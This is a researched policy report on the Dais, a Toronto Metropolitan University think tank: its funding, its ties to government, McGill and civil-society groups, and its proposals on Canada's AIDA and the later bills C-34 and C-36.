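# The Dais and Canadian AI policy: its relations with other organizations and its influence on federal law

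## What is the Dais, and who else shapes AI policy in Canada?

The Dais is a public policy and leadership think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU). Its staff publish research on technology (including artificial intelligence), education and democracy, run leadership programmes, and bring their proposals to governments and other institutions.

Canada entered 2026 without a general statute on AI, so its AI policy consists largely of spending programmes, research institutes, rules for the government's own use of AI, and advice. A few bodies can make binding rules, some distribute public money, and many, including the Dais, can only recommend.

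### How two institutes became the Dais

TMU had two policy organizations before the Dais existed. Sean Mullin founded the Brookfield Institute for Innovation + Entrepreneurship, which opened in 2015 and used data to study the shift to an innovation-driven economy. According to the Dais's website, a $16 million donation from Jack Cockwell, along with the Brookfield Partners Foundation, made the institute possible. The Leadership Lab followed in 2017, when the university was still called Ryerson. It trained leaders and worked on civic problems, such as how to build a more trustworthy and inclusive society.

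Karim Bardeesy co-founded the Leadership Lab. His later farewell letter, *So long and thanks for everything*, credits Mohamed Lachemi, the president of Toronto Metropolitan University, with investing in the idea, and Shoaib Ahmed and Sam Andrey with helping to launch the lab and make it grow. According to a Dais staff page, Bardeesy also took charge of the Brookfield Institute in January 2023, so the two organizations already shared a leader when they merged that spring. More than 400 people came to the Dais's launch party, which doubled as the after-party for the annual dinner of the Public Policy Forum, another Canadian think tank. The university's announcement, *New public policy and leadership institute officially launches at TMU* (2023), lists three areas of work: innovation and technology, education and skills, and democracy and trust.

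AI fits most obviously under the first of these. In that area, the Dais calls for "adopting new technology to grow our economy and governing it responsibly." On the same page of its website, it warns of "runaway technologies", among which it counts very powerful AI and online platforms. The Dais is a generalist body rather than a campaign against AI or a specialist AI safety organization, and it had a little over twenty staff as of 2024.

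Bardeesy led the Dais before he won a seat in the House of Commons on 28 April 2025. By then, André Côté was already interim executive director, according to the Dais's newsletter. He is now executive director, according to *André R Côté*, a profile from the Canadian education network EdCan. Côté has worked as a consultant, as chief operating and strategy officer of the start-up incubator NEXT Canada, and as a senior adviser to an Ontario deputy premier.

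### Who pays for it

The Dais says it gets roughly 14 percent of its revenue from the university and the rest from external contributors. It therefore has to keep finding funders, some of whom may have an interest in what its researchers conclude.

Under its published conditions, the Dais accepts money only from organizations that let it keep full editorial control and remain non-partisan. It refuses money from political parties, anyone explicitly affiliated with one, and funders who would restrict its research or policy recommendations or could damage its reputation or TMU's. It also promises to name all financial supporters on the material each project produces.

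These conditions still leave the Dais some room. The ban covers parties but not governments or companies, so a federal department or a technology firm can pay for Dais research about itself. The work must not "solely" serve a funder's commercial interests, but it may serve them in part. The Dais also vets its funders through an internal review, so readers have to rely on its own assurance of independence. The promise to name supporters on every project is the most useful condition for outsiders, because it lets them check who paid for a given report.

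### Who can make rules

Only Parliament can pass a federal statute on AI, though the provinces can legislate on it within their own jurisdiction. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that does most of the preparatory work, drafts AI policy and also promotes the AI industry. In February 2026, its associate deputy minister, Mark Schaan, described both roles to the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology (*Evidence*, 2026). He named two dangers for Canada: that the government fails to build the trust people need before they will use AI, and that the country invents the technology but fails to profit from it. A regulator that did not also promote the industry would probably have named only the first.

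Schaan also objected to the common description of AI as unregulated. He said Canada did not yet have a general AI statute, but AI is subject to the Criminal Code and to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, the federal privacy law for the private sector. Regulators in finance, transport and health have their own requirements, such as those for AI in medical devices. Three further departments, Justice, Canadian Heritage and Public Safety, share responsibility for online harms.

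The Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, oversees their use of AI. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess automated systems that support decisions about people. Under a companion tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, higher-risk systems need more detailed safeguards. These rules are binding on the government but don't apply to companies that sell AI to the public. Dominic Rochon, the government's chief information officer, told the same committee that a new public register already listed more than 400 federal AI projects.

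### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which is part of ISED, does research and testing and is not a regulator. Its stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. The risks it lists include harms that people already suffer, such as impersonation and fraud using synthetic content, and more speculative ones, such as highly capable systems that may be dangerous or may hinder human oversight.

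The federal government launched CAISI on 12 November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes two research streams. In one, independent researchers propose projects and receive grants through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization based in Toronto. In the other, the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, carries out government-directed projects on topics such as cybersecurity or joint work with safety institutes abroad.

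CIFAR's stream is the larger. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, put the federal contribution to it at $27 million. If the $27 million is part of the $50 million, as the announcement implies, that leaves about $23 million over five years for the National Research Council's projects, the office in Ottawa and the international work.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing prepared for the minister, describes what the first year or so of spending produced. CAISI backed ten short "catalyst" projects through CIFAR, on subjects such as misinformation and the alignment of models with human values. It also backed two longer collaborations, one on synthetic evidence in the justice system and one on dialect bias in AI models. The National Research Council's stream had 13 projects, including work on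 deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CAISI had also signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, and a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart to fund alignment research.

*AI for All*, the national strategy that the government released in June 2026, commits another $50 million to expand CAISI's capacity to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models openly. Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, lists the sum as a top-up to an existing programme, which would bring the total commitment to $100 million. The relevant passage of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) gives no time period for the new money. CAISI's original grant averaged $10 million a year, but these documents do not give enough information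 to work out its present annual budget.

It is even less clear who leads CAISI. Its official page names no director, and a search of other federal pages found none. The research programme at CIFAR has two co-directors, whom Brooks (2024) introduced in December 2024 in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, but they run the grants programme, not the institute.

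CAISI is still operating. In July 2026 it published guidance on what evaluators of AI systems should disclose. On 13 October 2026 Canada and the United Kingdom recommitted their two institutes to working together. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), but the two governments will only "explore" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

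The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, lists CAISI under "advisory bodies, offices or processes" in its database entry *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). That seems right, because CAISI can test a model and publish its findings, but none of its founding documents gives it the power to keep a model off the market. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, has complained to members of Parliament about this limit. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he called CAISI a step in the right direction with a very small budget and no mandate to monitor autonomous agents, and he asked for an institute that could respond to what it learns as well as publicize it.

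### Who distributes research money

CIFAR's role in Canadian AI extends well beyond CAISI. It is a registered charity supported by the federal, Alberta and Québec governments, foundations, companies and individuals. It runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which pay leading researchers to work in Canada. Its closest partners are the three national AI institutes, Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The federal government set up the institutes under the 2017 Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, whose first phase cost $125 million. The 2021 budget added $443 million for a second phase, partly to help the institutes turn research into products.

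*AI for All* continues in the same direction. In *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, McLauchlan (2026) reported funding for roughly 70 more research chairs and $130 million for commercialization, including support for founders who build companies on research ideas. The institutes will also help deliver the free AI training the government has promised all Canadians. They are primarily research bodies, but they have a direct stake in federal AI spending and form their views on policy as participants in the programme.

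The same people also help decide what the safety research covers. A council that guides CAISI's programme at CIFAR includes representatives of CIFAR, the National Research Council and all three institutes. The programme drew on an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Mila's founder Yoshua Bengio, for its first list of priorities. Canada has few AI safety researchers, so some overlap between those who advise on funding and those who receive it is hard to avoid.

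### Who can only advise

Some advisers sit on formal government bodies. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) has a general Advisory Council on AI, co-chaired by Diane Gutiw of the consultancy CGI and Olivier Blais of the AI firm Moov AI. It also has a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, which gives technical advice on risks and advises CAISI on its research priorities. ISED named Bengio as chair of this group. In October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney added a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Bengio, investors and company heads. The council will advise on the national strategy and on safety, according to *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026).

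University centres are also part of this group. The closest to the Dais is the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society at the University of Toronto, which studies the ethical and social implications of AI and other new technologies. Its leadership is more technical than the Dais's. The University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* announced the appointment of David Lie, a computer security researcher, as director, and of two AI safety researchers, Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, to chairs. According to the institute, Lie and Duvenaud joined the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, so the institute has a documented connection to CAISI.

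The public also helps shape AI policy, as do civil-society groups such as Tessari L'Allié's, which campaign for particular laws or institutions. Before *AI for All*, the government ran a national consultation that drew more than 11,000 submissions, and it heard separately from a 28-member task force (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026).

The Dais is one of these advisers. It cannot make rules, and it depends on grants from others, whereas CIFAR awards grants. It can influence federal AI policy only by persuasion, through its research, its testimony, the people it trains and the people it knows.

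### Main dates in federal AI policy

- **2017:** The federal government launches the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy.
- **June 2022:** The government tables the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as Part 3 of Bill C-27.
- **November 2024:** CAISI opens while AIDA is still before Parliament.
- **January 2025:** Bill C-27 dies when the parliamentary session ends, and AIDA dies with it.
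- **May 2025:** Evan Solomon becomes Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence.
- **4 June 2026:** Carney launches *AI for All*.

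## How is the Dais connected to government, the research institutes and civil society?

The Dais has documented ties to the federal government through people and money, and to civil-society groups through joint research and a signed letter. Almost no evidence links it to the publicly funded AI institutes.

### From the Dais to the government benches

The Dais's strongest tie to government is Karim Bardeesy. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Roles* page for him, he became parliamentary secretary to the minister of industry on 4 June 2025, five weeks after winning his seat. On 13 June he joined the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, and three days later he joined its agenda subcommittee, which helps plan its work. The committee had studied AIDA in the previous Parliament, and the Dais, then led by Bardeesy, had sent it proposed amendments.

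A parliamentary secretary is an MP who assists a minister. The secretary can answer for the minister in the House, speak for the government in debate and deal with committees and outside groups on the minister's behalf, but has no seat in cabinet, does not run the department and cannot introduce a government bill. Bardeesy assists the industry minister, while Evan Solomon, the AI minister, is responsible for AI policy. The two ministers' work is still closely connected, because both work with ISED, and the same senior official, Mark Schaan, has accompanied each of them to the committee.

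Bardeesy has raised AI regulation at least once at the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. According to the committee's *Evidence* for 9 March 2026, he spent most of his six minutes questioning Julien Billot, head of Scale AI, a Montreal organization that co-invests in industrial AI projects. He asked for examples of companies that use AI to get more from their existing workers. He then asked Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, about the claim that regulation scares off investment, which he attributed to multinationals and large cloud companies. Scassa answered that rules can help innovators know how to act, and that there are some innovations "we really need to get in the way of". Bardeesy had started a follow-up question when the chair cut him off for running over time.

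In that exchange, Bardeesy put an industry argument to a witness who was likely to dispute it, which either a supporter or an opponent of regulation might do. When Solomon defended *AI for All* before the same committee on 15 June 2026, four other Liberals asked the party's questions in the opening rounds. Neither hearing shows whether Bardeesy wants a new AI statute.

Karim Bardeesy had ties to the Liberal Party before he entered Parliament. The biography on his parliamentary website lists senior posts under two Liberal premiers of Ontario, Dalton McGuinty and Kathleen Wynne. He also ran for the Ontario Liberals in 2022, the year before the Dais came into being. His colleague Côté also has experience inside government, and a Dais staff page mentions earlier government work by Sam Andrey, the Dais's managing director.

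In his farewell letter of May 2025, Bardeesy mentioned directors on year-long leaves to pursue "other professional and personal opportunities". A search found no record of where they went, so it is unclear whether any followed him into public life, and they can't be counted as a tie to government or any other organization.

### Federal money

At least two federal bodies have paid for the Dais's work on AI. One is the National Research Council, which also carries out CAISI's government-directed projects. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database lists a grant from the council towards the Dais's consultations with the public and private sectors on AI computing and adoption. The legal recipient was Toronto Metropolitan University, and the agreement ended on 26 August 2025. The grant was intended to produce outreach on science, technology or science policy that fits the council's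 strategic priorities.

This grant began in 2024, when Bardeesy still led the Dais and held no public office. It was still running when he became parliamentary secretary to the industry minister, whose portfolio includes the council that funded it. The overlap lasted less than three months. The council had awarded the grant the year before his appointment, so he cannot have used the position to obtain it, and nothing suggests that he intervened later.

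The other funder is the Privacy Commissioner, who answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Generative AI, Privacy Policy and Young Canadians* (2025) describes a Dais project, led by Côté, on the privacy risks young people face when using generative AI at school and on social media. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and wrote case studies. They produced a report, a webinar and two short guides, one for policymakers and technologists and one for parents and teachers. The office funded the project through its Contributions Program and added a notice that the opinions were the authors' own. Such a notice protects the funder from being held to the findings, but it is weak evidence of how freely the researchers worked.

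Federal support for a third project, RAISE, is less certain. RAISE offers courses on privacy, bias and governance to teach nonprofit workers to use AI responsibly, and aims to reach more than 500 people. The Dais (2025) advertised the courses repeatedly on social media, but the posts did not name a funder. DIGITAL, a federally backed technology cluster, may have supported the programme, but this is unconfirmed. Any direct grant from ISED is also unconfirmed. Such a grant would matter more than either of the documented payments because ISED drafts AI policy.

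### Advice without a seat

The Dais had no representative among the 28 members of the task force that advised the government on its new AI strategy, according to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*. Taylor Owen, founding director of the Dais's closest academic partner, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, sat in the group on safe AI systems and public trust. Another member was the president of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a trade association for Canadian technology companies. Someone from that council had attended the Dais's 2023 roundtable on AIDA. The Dais could therefore reach people on the task force, but there is no record that it passed on its views through them.

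The Dais also used more ordinary routes, such as sending a submission to the public consultation that ran alongside the task force. Viet Vu, its manager of economic research, testified for a Senate of Canada committee's study of AI in the information and communication technology sector, on a panel with a researcher from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology. The invitation shows that the committee thought the Dais worth hearing, but committees also invite many other organizations, including some with opposing views.

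The Dais also brings politicians to its university. In September 2025, the month the government announced the task force, Solomon took questions at the TMU Democracy Forum, an event series that the Dais helps to promote and broadcast. Bardeesy returned for the same series on 12 November, six months after his farewell, to discuss civility in politics with Melissa Lantsman, the deputy leader of the Conservatives. Both events show that the Dais has good access to the governing party, and the second also shows some care to invite the opposition.

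### The missing link to the research institutes

The organizations that do Canada's publicly funded AI safety research are closely connected. For example, David Duvenaud of the Schwartz Reisman Institute told the industry committee in March 2026 that he received federal funding through that institute, the Vector Institute and a CIFAR chair. He also sits on the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group.

No comparable tie is on record for the Dais. When the government launched CAISI at Mila's offices in November 2024, Mila (2024) said the new institute would draw on the expertise of the National Research Council, CIFAR and the three national AI institutes. Amii's *Canadian AI Safety Institute* page lists the same partners. Neither source names the Dais as a founding partner, but both list only the main research partners, so CAISI may have consulted the Dais or may do so later.

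A search found no joint project between the Dais and CIFAR. The search covered the Dais only under its present name, and the Brookfield Institute may have worked with CIFAR before the 2023 merger. It is unclear whether the Dais has shared staff, events or grants with Mila or the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

The closest link to Mila is another of Bardeesy's government engagements. The programme for Mila's AI policy conference lists him as a parliamentary secretary on the opening panel with Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR. Bardeesy was also on the list to question Duvenaud's panel in Ottawa in March 2026, but the meeting started late and the chair dropped the last round of questions, which included his.

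The most likely reason for the gap is that CAISI and the Dais do different kinds of work. CAISI pays for research on how AI systems behave and how to make them safer. Most of its partners employ computer scientists, while the Dais employs policy analysts and economists. The only confirmed payment to the Dais from a CAISI partner, the National Research Council's grant, funded consultations on computing and adoption and had no stated connection to safety.

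### Joint work with McGill

The Dais's best-documented partnership on AI law is with Owen's centre at McGill, and it began before the Dais had its present name. In 2022, the Cybersecure Policy Exchange, a TMU programme that later became part of the Dais, published a critique of AIDA with the McGill centre and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Six people wrote it, including Andrey, Sonja Solomun of the McGill centre, and Christelle Tessono, a technology policy researcher who later worked at the Dais.

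The Dais's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) describes a one-day roundtable that the two Canadian partners held in October 2023 with more than 30 participants from universities, civil society and industry. The partners presented draft amendments and asked the participants to respond. They used the discussion in the submission, which they sent to the industry committee that November.

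The submission lists 29 people who agreed to be named. Nine were from the Dais and five from the McGill centre, so the hosts made up almost half of the list. The other 15 included people from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, the internet-rights group OpenMedia, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Fewer came from industry, mainly from the Council of Canadian Innovators and training or consulting firms. Nobody listed an affiliation with CIFAR, the three national AI institutes, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a federal department or a large AI developer.

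This was a gathering of critics and policy specialists more than a cross-section of everyone AIDA would have affected. Participants agreed most strongly that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill. Support for the individual amendments is harder to judge, because the submission reports what "participants" thought without giving numbers. The recommendations are those of the Dais and the McGill centre alone, and the submission makes clear that being listed as a participant does not imply endorsement.

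In her testimony on AIDA, Tessono told the industry committee that she was working with both the Dais and Right2YourFace, a civil society coalition concerned with facial recognition. She asked Parliament to take AIDA out of Bill C-27 and improve it through public consultation. Her work with both groups is a personal connection, and the Dais is not confirmed to be a member of the coalition.

### Which letters did it sign?

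Civil-society groups have made several joint appeals to Ottawa about AI, but the Dais is confirmed to have signed only one of them. In September 2023, 45 organizations and experts asked François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, to separate AIDA from the rest of Bill C-27. The Dais cited their letter two months later as evidence of a flawed process. In April 2024, the *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024) went further, asking the government to redraft the bill and calling the industry committee's study of it "hasty, confusing, and rushed". Whether the Dais signed either letter is unconfirmed.

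Two rival letters followed in the autumn of 2025, when the government gave the public 30 days to comment on its new AI strategy. The harsher one, the *Open letter on Canada's AI strategy* (2025), objected to the short deadline, to leading questions in the government's survey and to the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force. It demanded an extension to February 2026 and a new task force. According to Citizen Lab (2025), a University of Toronto research group whose members signed, the signatories refused to validate the consultation and planned a separate "People's Consultation on AI". The Centre for Free Expression, which belongs to the same university as the Dais, was also a signatory. Its *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation on AI* (2025) reports that 40 other organizations and more than 120 individuals signed.

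The Dais probably did not sign this letter, though that is unconfirmed, because it took part in the official consultation and publicized its submission on 13 November. On 26 November it called itself a "proud signatory" of the milder letter, *Canada's AI—Our Voices, Our Future*.

The milder letter makes some of the same complaints, including that the consultation was too short and that industry dominated the task force. But its signatories praised the decision to launch the task force and asked for better design rather than a delay. They proposed a permanent Civil Society and Communities Council to work beside the task force. The council would have had to approve the plan for public engagement and the benchmarks for trust and safety before the task force could finish its recommendations. They also wanted a plain-language assessment of how each proposal would affect marginalized groups, workers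 and the environment, and a public log of whom the government had consulted.

The government does not appear to have created that council. ISED's current list of AI advisory bodies does not include it, and the task force finished its work in June 2026. Solomon told the industry committee that month that he had set up an advisory council on AI and labour and was forming another for culture. These councils give two of the interests in the letter a regular way to advise the government, but he did not say that they would have the power to approve policy.

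### Do the ties to government compromise its independence?

The Dais insists on editorial control and refuses money from political parties, which addresses the usual worry that government funders will alter a think tank's conclusions. These rules are less useful against the risk that staff soften their criticism to stay on good terms with people in power. They apply to donors, so they don't cover the Dais's connection to a former director who is now a government MP.

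The public record only modestly supports this second worry. In 2023, when the Liberals were in government and a former Liberal candidate led the Dais, it told Parliament that the industry minister could not credibly both promote AI and regulate it. In November 2025, with Bardeesy in office, the Dais complained that the federal budget mentioned democracy only once. The letter it signed that month was addressed to 17 ministers, including the one he assists.

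The Dais chose what a sceptic could call the more polite of the two letters. It had taken a similar approach two years earlier, when it offered amendments to AIDA while others were asking the government to split up the bill. This preference for working within the official process predates both Bardeesy's election and the National Research Council's grant, so neither can be its original cause. His older Liberal connections could have played a part, though a belief that amendments work better than boycotts would also explain it.

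Funding probably affects what the Dais studies more than what it concludes. The National Research Council paid for consultations on AI computing and adoption that ended in August 2025. In November, the Dais's submission on the national strategy emphasized responsible adoption and investment in Canadian computing. The government was asking about those subjects anyway, so the grant may have had no effect. But the Dais depends on outside funders for most of its revenue, and editorial control over its reports does not give it the means to study subjects that nobody funds.

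## What did the Dais ask for in federal AI law, and what happened?

The Dais first tried to fix AIDA, the general AI law that the government proposed in 2022. After the government abandoned AIDA, the Dais argued for regulating AI through other laws instead. AIDA never passed, and the two bills that now address some of the same issues are still before Parliament.

### What AIDA would have done

AIDA would have applied mainly to companies that develop or operate "high-impact" AI systems. They would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risk of harm and of biased output. Harm meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Biased output meant output biased on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits.

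The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations. An AI and data commissioner, a senior official whom the industry minister would have chosen and could have overruled, would have enforced it. If the minister had reason to suspect a breach, the company could have been required to undergo an audit, but it could have done the audit itself or chosen and paid the auditor. Fines could have reached $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, according to Hemmadi (2023), in *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work*.

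Federal departments, Crown corporations, the military and the intelligence agencies were all exempt, because the bill relied on Parliament's power over trade and commerce.

The Dais's objections go back to November 2022, five months after the bill appeared. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues (2022) complained that Canada had invested in developing AI without a comparable effort to regulate it. They also criticized the bill's undefined scope and the commissioner's lack of independence.

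### The five amendments

The Dais and its McGill partner sent their amendments to the industry committee in November 2023, after the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, had proposed his own changes. Their submission was therefore partly a reply to his proposals.

The Dais wanted the act itself to set out the factors that make a system high-impact and to name a minimum set of such systems, with power to add more by regulation. Otherwise, nobody could tell from the bill which systems it covered. Champagne came closest to meeting this request. He proposed a list of classes that included tools for police, employers, health-care providers and courts. Companies would no longer have judged for themselves whether their systems qualified. The Dais called this a step in the right direction but feared that such a specific list would miss systems in financial services and immigration.

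The submission also called for basic transparency and accountability duties for lower-impact systems, and a ban on systems with "unacceptable" impact. It took this approach from the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk. It argued that any AI system can do harm in the wrong setting, and that regulators will always be slow to evaluate new ones. Champagne's list classed systems that use biometric data to infer someone's behaviour or state of mind as high-impact, which would have regulated them but left them legal. The Dais considered the practice pseudoscience and wanted it banned. Tessono later told the committee that the list was "far from enough" without clear prohibitions.

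The third request, for legislation on government use of AI, in effect called for a separate law. Andrey told the committee that AIDA would create a double standard, because a company that developed facial recognition for the police would have to follow the law but the police using it would not. The Dais thought the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions did not close this gap, because it left out internal uses such as hiring and was legally unenforceable. Andrey admitted that the change "would not be an easy amendment job". Champagne's list covered some tools that public bodies use, but did not remove the double standard.

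The Dais also wanted the definition of harm to include groups and communities. Racial profiling, for example, can be hard to prove in one person's case but obvious in the figures for a whole population. Election interference and environmental damage may have no single identifiable victim. The Treasury Board's directive already referred to "individuals or communities", so the federal government had wording it could copy. The accounts of Champagne's proposals by the Dais, Tessono and Hemmadi don't mention any change to this definition.

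Finally, the Dais wanted a commissioner independent of the industry minister, because the minister was also responsible for promoting AI. It asked that individuals and groups be able to complain directly to the commissioner, and that the commissioner be able to audit companies before anyone suspected a breach. AIDA had no complaints process, and Andrey thought the "reasonable grounds" the minister needed to open an investigation were a very high bar. The Dais also cited research showing that audits are worse when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

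Tessono went further than the submission. She wanted the commissioner to be able to impose penalties and to restrict or recall systems that broke the law. She also proposed that a parliamentary committee review the act regularly and that the minister be required to reply within 90 days. Champagne had offered the commissioner investigative powers, but Tessono thought these inadequate unless the commissioner was independent.

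None of this became law. The government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, which killed Bill C-27 and stopped the committee's study of it (Gowling WLG, 2026). Champagne's list of high-impact systems lapsed with the bill, so even the Dais's most successful request had no legal effect.

### A different approach in 2025

By the autumn of 2025, the government had signalled that a new version of AIDA was not a priority. The Dais' *Submission to the Consultation on Canada’s Renewed AI Strategy* accepted this and proposed other ways to regulate AI. It recommended that existing institutions work out how their own rules applied to AI and where the gaps were. New privacy and online safety laws would address the most immediate problems, such as deepfakes, risks to children and disinformation. The submission also called for the Privacy Commissioner, the Competition Bureau and a proposed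 online safety regulator to get the resources to enforce the rules, and for regulators to cooperate formally where their responsibilities overlapped.

The Dais modelled its proposal on Britain's 2023 framework, which relies on existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. The Dais thought this would be faster than building new structures.

The Dais still opposed leaving companies to decide how to label AI-generated content. Its earlier research had found that small labels did little to inform users, while labels that worked also reduced engagement. A platform that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to choose the less effective label.

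The new approach was partly consistent with the Dais's 2023 position that enforcing AIDA was too much for one commissioner and that several departments should share the work. But the 2025 recommendations left out some of its earlier demands, including the bans on unacceptable uses and the wider definition of harm. On government AI, the Dais now proposed building on the Treasury Board's recently updated directive and no longer asked for a separate statute. These omissions may reflect what the Dais thought it could get, because the submission does not withdraw the earlier demands.

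### What the government did in 2026

*AI for All* did not revive AIDA. Fasken's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, concluded that the government was likely to regulate AI piece by piece, through privacy reform, online safety law, standards, certification and rules for particular sectors. That is broadly what the Dais had recommended, although the details differ:

| The Dais's recommendation in 2025 | The government's position by December 2026 |
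|---|---|
| Ask existing institutions to assess how their rules apply to AI | No such task among the strategy's key actions on protecting Canadians |
| Use privacy and online safety law against deepfakes, risks to children and disinformation | Two bills before Parliament, plus a promise to protect elections from AI-enabled misinformation |
| Strengthen new and existing regulators | A new commission for online safety and privacy, which would take over the Privacy Commissioner's private-sector role |
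| Support technical standards | Renewed funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme |
| Set up lasting forms of public participation, such as citizens' assemblies | No such body among the strategy's key actions on empowering Canadians |

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, followed on 10 June 2026. It covers social media and AI chatbots and would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce its rules, according to a Government of Canada backgrounder (2026). Chatbot providers would have duties covering harmful content, harmful chatbot behaviour and responses to users in crisis. Large services would also need a digital safety plan. Social media companies would have to bar users under 16 from holding accounts until the commission approved the companies' plans.

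Approving these plans is a form of oversight before harm occurs, which was also the purpose of the Dais's pre-emptive audits. The bill requires platforms to address hate speech, so it covers at least one harm to groups. But it is much narrower than AIDA. It would not cover an AI system that screens job applicants, for instance, because such a system is neither a social media service nor a chatbot.

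Some systems of that kind would come under Bill C-36, which Solomon, the AI minister, introduced on 15 June. It would replace the main part of the federal privacy law for businesses, recognize privacy as a fundamental right and add rules on automated decisions. The highest penalties would be $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Gowling WLG. The bill leaves out AIDA, but Gratton, in *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)*, described it as substantially similar to the privacy part of Bill C-27, apart from changes such as its new enforcement system.

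Neither bill covers government AI in general. The government has promised only to continue reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs its own use of personal information.

C-34 is further along. Geist (2026), a law professor, reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. He also criticized the government for leaving dozens of important questions to future regulations. Critics had said much the same of AIDA. By 5 December, the committee had one day of testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

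C-36 has made little progress. The bill's official page, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed it awaiting second-reading debate in July, and a search of November news found no later stage. Even if it passes, it may not take effect until about 2030, according to an estimate by Geist in Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

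A search found no public response from the Dais to Bill C-34 or Bill C-36, and recent entries in its *News and Announcements* include nothing on either. The search did not cover every item on the Dais's website or every brief to the heritage committee, so a response may exist.

### Following one request: an independent regulator

The Dais has asked for independent oversight of AI more consistently than for almost anything else, and the government has now proposed a new regulator. Independent oversight is therefore a good test of whether the Dais influenced the law.

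The joint report raised the issue of the commissioner's independence from the minister in 2022, and the Dais made specific proposals a year later. Its first choice was for Parliament to appoint the commissioner, as it does the Privacy Commissioner and the Auditor General. Its second was for cabinet to make the appointment on a minister's recommendation, as it does for the Competition Commissioner. AIDA provided the least independence, since the minister alone would choose the commissioner.

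A senior government official defended that choice to reporters in 2023, saying that several other regulators did not answer to Parliament either, and that keeping the commissioner inside ISED would keep enforcement close to policy work on a fast-changing technology. The first point is fair, but it doesn't address the complaint that the minister in charge would also be promoting the industry.

In 2025, the Dais still wanted "strong and independent oversight", though no longer from a single AI commissioner. In 2026, Bill C-34 proposed creating the Digital Safety Commission, and Bill C-36 proposed renaming it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and adding privacy to its work. One member, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would handle complaints and investigations (Fasken, 2026), and the full commission could review that member's decisions. People could therefore complain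 to the commission about a company's use of their data, which resembles what the Dais had requested for AI.

The new body would be less independent than the Dais's first choice. According to OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, cabinet would appoint the commission, which would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. OpenMedia is campaigning against this part of the bill, so its description is not neutral. If it is right, the appointment process matches the Dais's second choice, but the reporting line recreates the conflict of interest that the Dais objected to in AIDA. Privacy oversight would also become less independent, because the present Privacy Commissioner answers to Parliament. In 2025, the Dais had asked for more resources for that office, but C-36 would instead remove its authority over businesses.

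The part of the outcome that matches the Dais's requests has other plausible sources. Owen pointed out in *Four things to watch out for in the Digital Safety Act* that Bill C-63, the online harms bill that failed in the previous Parliament, already included an independent regulator. C-34 repeats much of that bill's first part, according to OpenMedia's *The Safe Social Media Act needs major fixes* (2026). Owen, the Dais's partner at McGill, had advised the government on what became its online harms policy. He later recommended a digital safety commission for social platforms and consumer AI in his memo for the task force, and that proposal is much closer to C-34 than anything in the Dais's submissions. Another task force member, Doyin Adeyemi, wanted a regulator that could audit AI systems, according to Hemmadi's *Canada’s AI task force is split* (2026).

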